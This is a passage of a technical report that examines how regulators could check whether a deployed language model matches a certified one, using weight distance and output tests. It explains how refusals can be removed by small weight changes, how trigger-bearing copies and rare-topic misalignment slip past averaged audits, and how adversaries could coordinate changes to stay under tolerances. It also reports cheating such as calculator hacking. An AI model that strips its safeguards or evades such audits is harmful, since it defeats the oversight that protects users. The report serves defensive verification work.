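For a transformer, the design behind most language models, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) allows g to reorder the units in each feed-forward layer, reorder the attention heads (parallel parts of the attention layers), and rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer. A good g can be found by comparing how the units respond to shared data, minimising the weight distance directly, or learning g by training. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) adds reordering of the vocabulary, which determines the order of entries in the tables at both ends of the network. Rescaling also affects the distance. When Wang applied scale changes that cancel out between neighbouring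 tables, the relative distance grew 7 to 23 times, although the cosine similarity stayed above 0.94.

A search for the best alignment g may miss it, but any alignment the software finds gives an upper limit on the true distance. A poor alignment can therefore cause a false rejection but never a false acceptance.

### Multiplying worst cases through the layers

The spectral norm ranked the two tables correctly, so the authority might switch to it. To guarantee anything about the whole model, the authority would still need to know how much a small change in one layer can grow by the time it reaches the output.

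Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a limit for networks of d layers with ReLU units. If the original tables are W₁ to W_d, the changes are U₁ to U_d, and no input is longer than B, then the output changes by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂) · (‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_d‖₂/‖W_d‖₂),

provided that no ‖Uᵢ‖₂ exceeds ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d. The product appears because each layer can stretch a difference by up to its own spectral norm, and a difference that starts early passes through all the later layers. The constant e ≈ 2.718 allows for the changed layers stretching slightly more than the originals.

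Suppose a network has 32 layers, each like the random table above.

1. The theorem applies only if each layer's change has a spectral norm of at most 2.56/32 = 0.08. Rounding to 4 bits gives 0.37, so the theorem has no bearing on the 4-bit copy at all.
2. For smaller changes, suppose the authority lets the output move by 1 on inputs of length 1. This is generous, since the typical output for such an input has a length of only about 0.06. The limit on each layer's change is then 1/(e × 32 × 2.56³¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.
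3. A common 16-bit format keeps eight significant bits. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the nearest numbers to a weight w in this format are |w|/256 to |w|/128 away. For a weight of 0.02 that is roughly 0.0001. Moving one such weight by one step already exceeds the limit tens of billions of times over.

The guaranteed radius contains the certified weights and practically nothing else.

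The bound is so loose because it assumes that each layer's output aligns exactly with the next layer's most sensitive direction, 32 times in a row. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* pointed out in 2019 that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, because the spectral norm of a layer is rarely below 1.

Better training narrows the gap but makes the model less accurate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited every layer during training to guarantee a worst-case bound on how much a change to the input could change the network's output. With 145 million weights and a bound below 10, their model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, yet the largest value anywhere inside that network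 was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. The bound is also relevant to changes in the weights, because the effect of changing an early layer's weights depends on how strongly the later layers respond to changes in their inputs.

The authority could give up on a guarantee and cap the spectral norm of each table's change at, say, 0.4. That would rule out the rank-one change of strength 4, but an adversary could still coordinate changes across tables. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. Rounding errors from 32 layers point in unrelated directions, so on a typical input they add up to about √32 × 0.18 ≈ 1. An adversary who makes a change of strength 0.37 in each layer, all pushing the total in the same direction, can reach 32 × 0.37 ≈ 12 on the inputs they target. (Both sums ignore any amplification by later layers.) The cap would also refuse many honest users. A LoRA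 adapter for legal translation also concentrates its change in a few directions, so its spectral norm may be as high as that of an adapter that removes refusals.

### How few weights carry the refusals

The altered table is an invented example, but most of the evidence suggests that a small change can also remove the behaviour that authorities care about from a real model. That behaviour might instead be spread so widely through the model that removing it would take a large change.

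*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the directions in the weight tables, were critical for refusals and mattered little for anything else. Without them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0 to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. In the random table above, setting 3% of the weights to zero would give a relative distance of √0.03 ≈ 17% if those weights were of ordinary size, which is close to the 14% for rounding. By a count of changed weights, the model without refusals would be far closer to the original than the rounded one, because only 3% of its weights changed, compared with nearly 100% for rounding.

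Two models from one family are limited evidence, but later work supports the finding. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three models before any safety training. The models already refused some harmful requests, and this weak tendency depended on 0.74% to 0.80% of their parameters. Disabling those parameters raised compliance with the harmful requests in a standard test from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%. Disabling the same number at random had a much smaller effect. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several studies that put the share in safety-trained models below 1%, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites others in which removing 1% to 5% of the units substantially damaged safety training but had little effect on general ability.

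Despite this concentration, forbidding changes to the critical weights may not preserve refusals, because those weights are not a fixed set. Yu and colleagues searched the same model several times independently and found sets that shared only 26% of their members, though each set could produce refusals alone. Wei and colleagues tried freezing the weights that mattered most to refusals. With 67% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still left a model that answered 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism.

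Refusals also don't increase steadily as the weights approach those of a safer model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied blocks of feed-forward weights from models with extra safety training into paired models without it. Layers 8 to 11 had the most effect in all six searches. Each copied block brings the hybrid closer to the safety-trained model in Frobenius distance, yet in five of the six searches at least one added block reduced the number of refusals. Most of these tests used only 30 prompts, so a single drop could be chance, but drops in five of six searches are harder to attribute to chance.

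Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested a change of the lowest possible rank. They repeated an experiment that Turner and colleagues had published in 2025 with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training a single rank-one adapter on bad financial advice. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers, 0.05% as many as the table. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply. The effect was sensitive to details of the data. Further training on good advice at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the good answers as short as the bad ones. The adapter had no strong effect on the model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The experiment supports the claim that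 narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour through a tiny change, but not that it will do so reliably. It also shows that limiting a change's rank does not limit its strength, since the software multiplied this rank-one correction by 256.

A weight change that strengthens refusals can be as small as one that weakens them. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) proposes a rank-one change that strengthens them, building on the finding that in many chat models one direction largely controls whether the model refuses. Every norm gives a weight change Δ and its opposite −Δ the same value, so a copy that refuses more and a copy that refuses less can be equally far from the certified model.

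### What ordinary training does to the distance

Wang measured these distances for ordinary releases, using eight pairs of models. Each pair was a base model that had only learned to predict text and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The average relative distance ranged from 0.6% for Mistral-7B to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B, and was below 5% for six of the eight pairs. Instruction training therefore usually moves the weights less than 4-bit rounding does. Another table in his preprint gives 1.6% for Mistral, but the comparison holds with either figure.

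He also found some support for distance as a measure. Across the eight pairs, larger distances went with larger gains on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.82). He warns against reading much into eight pairs that differ in design and training data, and says that a small distance does not rule out a change in behaviour.

A limit on the rank of the change would work no better for these models. Wang tried to approximate each change in three Qwen models with a low-rank one, to within 5% of its Frobenius norm. In all but one of 88 blocks, the approximation took more numbers to store than the whole block, so the changes were close to full rank. A rank limit would therefore exclude these ordinary fine-tunes but allow Rao and colleagues' adapter.

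Longer training produces larger distances. Qwen's models for programming and mathematics come from the same base models as its general assistants, but their developer trained them on much more specialised text. Their relative distances from the base ranged from about 30% to 83%. Such figures may help to show whether one model descends from another, but not whether it is dangerous.

### Changes that rounding undoes

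So far the 4-bit copy has been the harmless case, but it is less harmless when the approved behaviour depends on small changes to the weights. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, and an authority might require it for approval.

*QUAIL* (2026) measured how far one unlearning method moved the weights. About 83% of them stayed exactly the same, the average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165. The levels used in 4-bit rounding were 0.268 apart, so at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same level as before unlearning, compared with about 99% for 8-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes 4-bit rounding as returning the model to its state before unlearning. A 4-bit copy of a certified model could therefore regain knowledge that the model lacked when the authority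 certified it.

The problem is worst when the quantization levels are far apart. Under the formula in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, the spacing depends on the largest weight in the table, so a few unusually large weights make the rounding coarser for all the others. The spacing in *QUAIL* is about 27 times that in the worked example. A finer quantizer would preserve more of the unlearning.

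*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger weight changes in selected layers so that more of them survive rounding, which makes the removal of dangerous knowledge more durable. A rule that treats small weight changes as a sign of safety would favour the less durable version.

### What weight distance does to the eight copies

Suppose the authority sets a tolerance of 15% on relative Frobenius distance, just large enough to accept the rounded table. The figures below come from the random table, except those for the specialised copy, which come from Wang's models instead.

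| Copy | Relative distance | Result at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saved | 0 | Accepted |
| Renumbered | About 141%; 0 after alignment | Accepted only after alignment |
| 4-bit | 9% to 14% | Accepted |
| Pruned | 12% without the smallest 30% of weights; 27% without the smallest half | Depends on the share |
| Specialised | Often under 5%; 30% or more after long training | Depends on the amount of training |
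| Unguarded | 5% for a rank-one change | Accepted |
| Trigger | As little as the unguarded copy | Accepted |
| Student | Undefined, because the tables differ in size | Refused |

The rule treats the honest copies fairly well, and users could calculate in advance whether a copy will pass. It fails on the unguarded and trigger copies. The authority needs a tolerance of at least 9% to 14% to accept the 4-bit copy and one below 5% to refuse a rank-one change of strength 4, so no single tolerance does both. For the trigger copy, the adversary can align v with the internal pattern that the secret phrase produces, and the change may have less effect than rounding on other inputs.

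With a much tighter tolerance of 0.5%, a rank-one change to the random table could have a strength of at most 0.41, about equal to the worst effect of 4-bit rounding. The rule would still accept the re-saved copy, the renumbered copy after alignment, and copies that a user converted from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which moves each weight by at most 1/256, or 0.4%. It would refuse the 4-bit copy and most specialised ones, so it would be only slightly more permissive than a hash of the contents. It would also be less secure than a hash, since an adversary could spread changes over many tables or, if each accepted copy became the new reference, make repeated small changes. Even 0.5% may not be safe for a whole model. By Wang's lower figure for Mistral, all the training that turned the base model into an assistant moved the weights by 0.6%.

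## Measuring how far the outputs differ

The weight-distance rule accepts the unguarded copy because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the answers. An authority could compare the answers instead. It would choose a set of test prompts, run the certified model and the candidate on each, and calculate an output divergence, which measures how much their output probabilities differ. This works for models of any size, so the authority could also compare the student copy with the certified model. The function test required agreement on every input, which nobody can check for a language model. An output divergence covers only the chosen prompts, usually as an average.

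### Four measures

Suppose the first token of a model's reply to a certain request can only be "No" or "Sure". The certified model gives each token y probability p(y), and the candidate gives it q(y).

- Top-token agreement is the share of prompts that meet the Top-1 condition, the same most likely token from both models.
- Total variation is half the sum of the differences, ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for models that never produce the same token.
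- KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, over tokens drawn from the first model. It is infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first can produce, and it usually changes if the two models swap places.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares answers through a similarity score called a kernel. It adds the average similarity of two answers from the certified model to that of two answers from the candidate, then subtracts twice the average similarity of one answer from each. If the models are the same, the result is zero.

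MMD compares pairs of answers, here with a similarity of 1 if they are the same token and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the certified model says "No" with probability 0.9 and the candidate with probability 0.6. Two answers from the certified model match with probability 0.82, two from the candidate match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. The table gives this case and two others.

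| "No" / "Sure", certified | "No" / "Sure", candidate | Same top token? | Total variation | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | No | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 0.0002 |

In the last row, the candidate outputs "Sure" a hundred times as often as the certified model. Total variation and MMD are smaller here than for the near-tie in the first row, and top-token agreement does not detect the change. KL divergence is larger, by a factor of about 45 when weighted by the candidate's probabilities, so an authority worried about new behaviour in the candidate would prefer KL(q‖p).

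Someone with both sets of weights can go through an answer token by token and compare the probabilities the two models assign. An outsider who sees only text has to compare samples of whole answers, and two samples of long answers may not have a single exact match even if the same model wrote both. MMD can still compare them by using a kernel that measures partial similarity, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. But that kernel can miss real differences. Suppose one model always answers "yes yes" or "no no" and another always answers "yes no" or "no yes", each with equal probability. Both models output "yes" half the time in each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer.

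### A test for identical models

Companies that sell access to openly available models may serve a compressed or altered copy without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a four-step, two-sample test for customers who see only the model's text output.

1. Draw answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how far the two samples differ, such as the MMD.
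3. Pool the answers, shuffle the labels that record which model each came from, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. If it is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, conclude that the models differ.

Shuffling works because the labels carry no information if the models are the same. Suppose 9 of 10 answers from the certified model are "yes", compared with 4 of 10 from the candidate. Of all the ways to divide these 20 answers into two groups of ten, 5.7% give a gap at least as large, so the p-value is 0.057 and the test does not reject at the 0.05 level. If only 3 of the candidate's answers were "yes", the p-value would be 0.02 and the test would reject. The 0.05 level sets the rate of false alarms at about 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real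 difference.

Gao and colleagues measured the power of the MMD test on five models, which they altered by compressing them or by adding a hidden statistical mark to their text. They collected 10 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 Wikipedia excerpts. The test's median power was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when the models were trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text.

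The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one company's service) from nine companies in summer 2024, covering four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits. The test flagged 11 endpoints. One company's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the original, as large as the MMD between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model. One researcher co-founded one of the nine companies, and that company passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider learned of the results before publication.

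A flag doesn't reveal the cause. The company might have compressed the model, retrained it, or run the right weights on unusual software.

### Why one model gives varying answers

The output difference that one unchanged model shows between runs or machines is its noise floor. Several things produce it.

Rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms, as with the renumbered copy. Chips save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can affect how the additions are grouped. Different chips and different kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip) also group them differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the software picks, and then all the text after it may differ.

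*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) plots GPT-4.1's probabilities over two weeks for the one-letter prompt "x". Each token's probability fluctuated around an average. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token. The full answers never matched exactly. Li and colleagues, who kept the program, settings and machine the same, did get exact matches.

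The software that runs a model can matter far more than rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models through a reference program and five popular alternatives. They kept the weights, the 16-bit precision and the type of chip the same, sent one request at a time, and always took the most likely token. On a test of school mathematics, one 7-billion-weight model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, and its answers differed on 27% of the questions. Most scores were identical in all twelve repeated runs, so the gaps between programs were mostly systematic.

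These are extreme cases. A 30-billion-weight model's score on the same test varied by only 0.09 percentage points across all six programs, and the error in the logarithm of the top token's probability was usually below 0.01, or about 1% of the probability. Pape and colleagues trace the differences to shortcuts that speed up the arithmetic and to each program's default rules for adjusting probabilities, which an operator can correct. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) extends the comparison to settings where the program picks tokens at random.

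The most awkward result for an authority is that the success rate of prompts written to defeat one model's refusals varied by 8.9 points depending only on the program used to run the model. The same certified weights can therefore be better guarded against such prompts in one installation than in another.

An authority could measure the noise floor by running the certified model on all the machines and programs it plans to allow and comparing the outputs. If the tolerance were set below that level, the certified model itself would fail the test. Allowing only one program on one kind of chip would lower the floor, but would give up much of the flexibility a looser test is meant to provide.

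### What compression does to the answers

Light compression changes the text of answers so little that it is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each of four models and their 8-bit copies. The classifiers told the original from the copy with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although a similar classifier can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues also applied the MMD test to 8-bit copies. Its power stayed below 0.2 for the smaller models and was usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate. For a larger model, the power fell to about that level when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

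These figures look worse than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report, but theirs is a median across several models and kinds of change, so individual cases can be worse. Cai and colleagues compared five models and found that 8-bit compression changed each one's general-knowledge score by less than half a point. The school mathematics score fell by at most 3.8 points, much less than the largest gap that Pape and colleagues found between programs running uncompressed weights.

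Four-bit copies are easier to detect. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needed only one answer per prompt from the audited service.

1. For each of 100 prompts, they took one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy.
2. They scored every answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stood, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the answer.
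3. They noted where the service's answer ranked among the 100 trusted ones.
4. They checked whether the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top over all the prompts, as they should if both models are the same.

Researchers replaced a varying share of the answers, from none to all, with answers from an altered copy, and averaged each test's power over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05. The rank test scored 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three models, and the MMD test scored 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Neither test scored above 0.16 against 8-bit copies.

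The audits also show that a trivial difference can set off a test. The MMD test flagged one Mistral service every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the service 21% of the time. When the same model ran on two types of Nvidia chip, the MMD test still raised an alarm in 8% to 14% of trials, and the rank test in 6% to 9%.

### Tests that detect a single training step

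The tests so far discard most of the information, because a sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Some services also report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" ten times to each of two endpoints, ask for one token of output, and average the log-probability of each token over the ten repetitions. Their statistic is the mean gap between these averages,

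S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|,

where n is the number of tokens that appear in the results, and ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average log-probabilities of token i at the two endpoints. Shuffling the labels then gives a p-value as before.

The sensitivity experiment used 58 altered versions of each of five models, 290 in all, made by fine-tuning, LoRA training, pruning and adding random noise to the weights. The score was the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5.

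| Test | Score over 290 altered copies | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its advantage there is mainly lower cost. It was much more sensitive to small changes, detecting a single step of full fine-tuning on one example and the pruning of about 0.1% of the weights. The MMD test was equally reliable only when half the weights had been removed.

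LoRA training was hard for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA moving the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. After 256 steps, the distance from the original was 0.000014 for LoRA and 0.0035 for full fine-tuning. Both used a very low learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. With a rate 100 times higher and 500 training examples, Zhu and colleagues detected LoRA changes within the first pass through the data. The difficulty therefore comes from the small size of Chauvin and colleagues' LoRA updates, and not every LoRA adapter would be hard to detect.

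Chauvin and colleagues also used their test to monitor 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. In one case the printed tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a tokenizer update. Nobody has confirmed the changes, since the two companies that replied declined to give details. The test cannot tell a new model from new software, which they consider acceptable because a customer would want to hear about either. But a chip that enforced such a test would block a routine software update.

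### "Identical" or "near enough"

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence that two models differ, which depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the certified model says "yes" 50% of the time and the candidate 50.5%. With 100 answers from each, chance variation hides the difference. With a million from each, the gap is seven times its standard error, and the p-value is nearly zero. An authority that used a test for identical models would therefore refuse every 4-bit copy if it collected enough answers, but accept many altered copies if it collected few. A test with a power of 0.2 passes an altered copy four times out of five, whether or not the alteration matters.

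*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether a candidate model is close enough to the certified one. Its example is a regulator that has certified a model and wants to check what a company is now serving. The test starts from the assumption that the distance between the two models is at most ε, and it rejects the candidate only on evidence that the distance is larger. The auditor chooses both ε and the behaviour to measure.

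1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for the chosen behaviour, such as how toxic it is. Call the scores b and b′.
2. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number that separates the two models as well as possible.
3. The auditor keeps a running total W, which starts at 1. After each prompt, W is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
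4. If W reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the distance exceeds ε.

With ε = 0.05 and a constant gap φ(b) − φ(b′) of 0.2, W grows by about 14% per prompt and reaches 20 after 23 prompts. With a gap of 0.04, W shrinks. If the true distance is within ε, W has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor can check W after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues first tried the strictest version of the test, with ε = 0, on three models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, it detected almost 80% of even the least changed copies within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. The researchers leave the choice of ε to the auditor, because the right value depends on the use.

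The authority bears the burden of proof here. A candidate passes unless the evidence shows that it is outside the tolerance, so a short test favours acceptance. For a dangerous model, the authority might prefer to refuse the candidate unless the evidence shows that it is within the tolerance.

Allowing a tolerance means that testing requires more samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) analyses tests that must accept anything within a distance ε₁ and reject anything beyond ε₂, and proves that the number of extra samples depends on ε₁/ε₂². This quantity is 5 for limits of 0.05 and 0.1. Halving both limits doubles it to 10, so a stricter authority needs more samples even if the ratio between its limits stays the same.

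### Calibrating on a list of acceptable variants

Another approach is to list the variants the authority would accept and set the tolerance just wide enough to cover them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for customers who suspect a service of answering some requests with a cheaper model. Its list has 16 to 19 legitimate ways to serve a model, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt, and 8-bit or 4-bit weights. Mei, Tian and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies and developed the test themselves, so nobody independent has yet checked the results.

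The test uses the trusted model to calculate how surprising each answer is. For the token at step t, the surprise sₜ is −ln of its probability. The expected surprise Hₜ is the average over all the tokens the model might have chosen, and σₜ² is the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

The test then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch center on zero. This corrects for changes that affect every answer, such as a different temperature setting. A substitute model still gives a few very surprising answers after this correction, so the test counts the answers with z above 3. The tolerance is the highest count that the acceptable variants normally produce, between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

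On 26 honest endpoints for two recent models, from Alibaba and Google, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same list of acceptable variants, adapted versions of the rank test and the MMD test detected none of the 10% substitutions. Both tests were originally designed to compare a service with one reference, and the adaptation made them cover much more variation.

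Like any tolerance, this one also lets through unacceptable models that look no more unusual than the most unusual acceptable variant. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Alibaba model. In audits with long answers, the test caught that release at most 7% of the time when it ran on the developer's own platform, even if it wrote a quarter of the answers. The test also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the approved-model list included one default system prompt. If the list allowed any system prompt, those would be false rejections.

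None of these tests shows which differences matter. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions and on harmful question-and-answer data, and their test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the gap in their scores on programming problems, and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). The authority therefore has to build its priorities into the prompts and the scoring. If it cares about refusals, it should include dangerous requests and score whether the model refuses each one.

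### Seven of the copies under an output test

The table compares a thorough test of whether two models are identical with a test that has enough tolerance to accept the 4-bit copy. It leaves out the trigger copy, whose secret phrase would not appear in an ordinary set of prompts. The verdicts in the last column are estimates, since no single experiment has measured all seven copies in the same way.

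| Copy | Test for identical models | Tolerance that admits the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Re-saved | Accepted | Accepted |
| Renumbered | Accepted, as differences come only from rounding | Accepted |
| 4-bit | Refused | Accepted |
| Pruned | Refused, even for a very light cut | Depends on the share |
| Specialised | Refused | Depends on the prompts and the amount of training |
| Unguarded | Refused | Refused if the prompts include enough dangerous requests |
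| Student | Refused | Probably refused, unless it imitates its teacher closely |

The choice of prompts determines whether the specialised and unguarded copies still count as the certified model. On a set of legal texts to translate, the specialised copy may differ from the certified model more than the unguarded copy does, because its training changed exactly those answers. On dangerous requests, the unguarded copy should differ more. If the authority scores only whether the model refuses, the altered models in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which answered over 90% of harmful requests instead of none, would have a total variation of more than 0.9 from the originals. A 4-bit or specialised copy that kept its refusals would score close to 0.

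An output test can therefore distinguish the 4-bit copy from the unguarded one, which weight distance could not do. It works only if the authority knows which requests to test and those requests make up enough of the test set to affect the average.

The student copy is the hardest to predict. Gao and colleagues' test distinguished most pairs of different models every time, but some pairs within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. They found that models from one family give more similar answers than models of the same size from different families, which suggests that training data affects the answers more than size does. A student trained on the certified model's outputs could give even more similar answers, and an output test would then accept a model that has none of the certified weights.

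## What a small average difference in outputs leaves open

An authority that compares a candidate with the certified model on a few thousand prompts, and finds little difference, will want to conclude that the two behave alike. That conclusion needs three assumptions:

1. The test prompts represent what people will ask the model.
2. A difference that is small on average is small on every prompt.
3. A difference that is small for each token is small over a whole task.

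The trigger copy violates assumption 2 by design, but an honest user's copy can violate any of them by accident.

### Topics the prompts leave out

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on cooking recipes, four-fifths of them ordinary and the rest fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking, 100 times each, and counted the misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they were given a nautical setting, it did so 4.3% of the time for how to make quick money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time for what to do when bored on a fishing trip. The fine-tuned model scored as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness with no mention of the sea.

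An output test would probably miss a fault that affects only a rare topic. If one prompt in a thousand concerns the sea, and the modified copy answers 5% of those badly, a test of 3,000 prompts would include about three on the sea and have only a 14% chance of producing at least one bad answer.

In another experiment, the training data mixed helpful conversations with computer code that had security flaws. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that told the model to answer in a programming format, 25% were. This is a problem for a rule that certifies the weights but lets each business write its own system prompt, because a harmless-looking instruction can bring out behaviour that never appeared in testing. However, Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and the training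 data was deliberately bad.

Fine-tuning on well-meant data can have a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on good answers raised the share of bad answers on the matching test in each of three areas, including privacy and safety. The share did not rise considerably on general alignment tests. The specialised copy could therefore change in this way without its maker or the authority noticing.

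The obvious remedy is to take the prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI tried this. They cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

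Two of their results limit how far an authority could rely on this. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for misbehaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which the researchers expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service, which engineering might fix.

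An authority would not have a company's private logs, but Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of conversations still gave useful, though weaker, forecasts. Conversations with a general assistant would represent use of the certified model but not of the specialised copy, which lawyers will use on contracts.

### Averages and rare prompts

Let D(x) be the probability that a prompt is x, and TV(x) the total variation between the two models' answers to it. The average is

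Σ D(x) · TV(x).

Total variation never exceeds 1, so if the models differ only on prompts that contain a certain phrase, the average is at most the combined probability of those prompts. If the phrase appears in one prompt in a million, the average is at most 0.000001, however extreme the behaviour it triggers. By comparison, a harmless near-tie between two tokens on a single prompt gave 0.02 in the earlier example. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a rare but drastic change can add more to the average, but only if the test includes a prompt that reveals it.

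The same problem affects a count of bad answers. If the candidate answers badly at a true rate r, the chance that n independent prompts produce no bad answer is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 3,000 prompts without a bad answer, an authority can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 bad answers per million queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean answers, and a person or program would have to judge each one.

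Real traffic is large enough for this to matter. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect rates as low as about 0.003%, or 30 cases in a million conversations, and say traditional stress tests remain necessary for the rarest risks.

Randomness in sampling is another source of rare events, because a model can refuse the same prompt thousands of times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. For each request, they generated one reply by always choosing the most likely token and 10,000 replies by random sampling.

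| Model | Requests answered in the single reply | Requests answered at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
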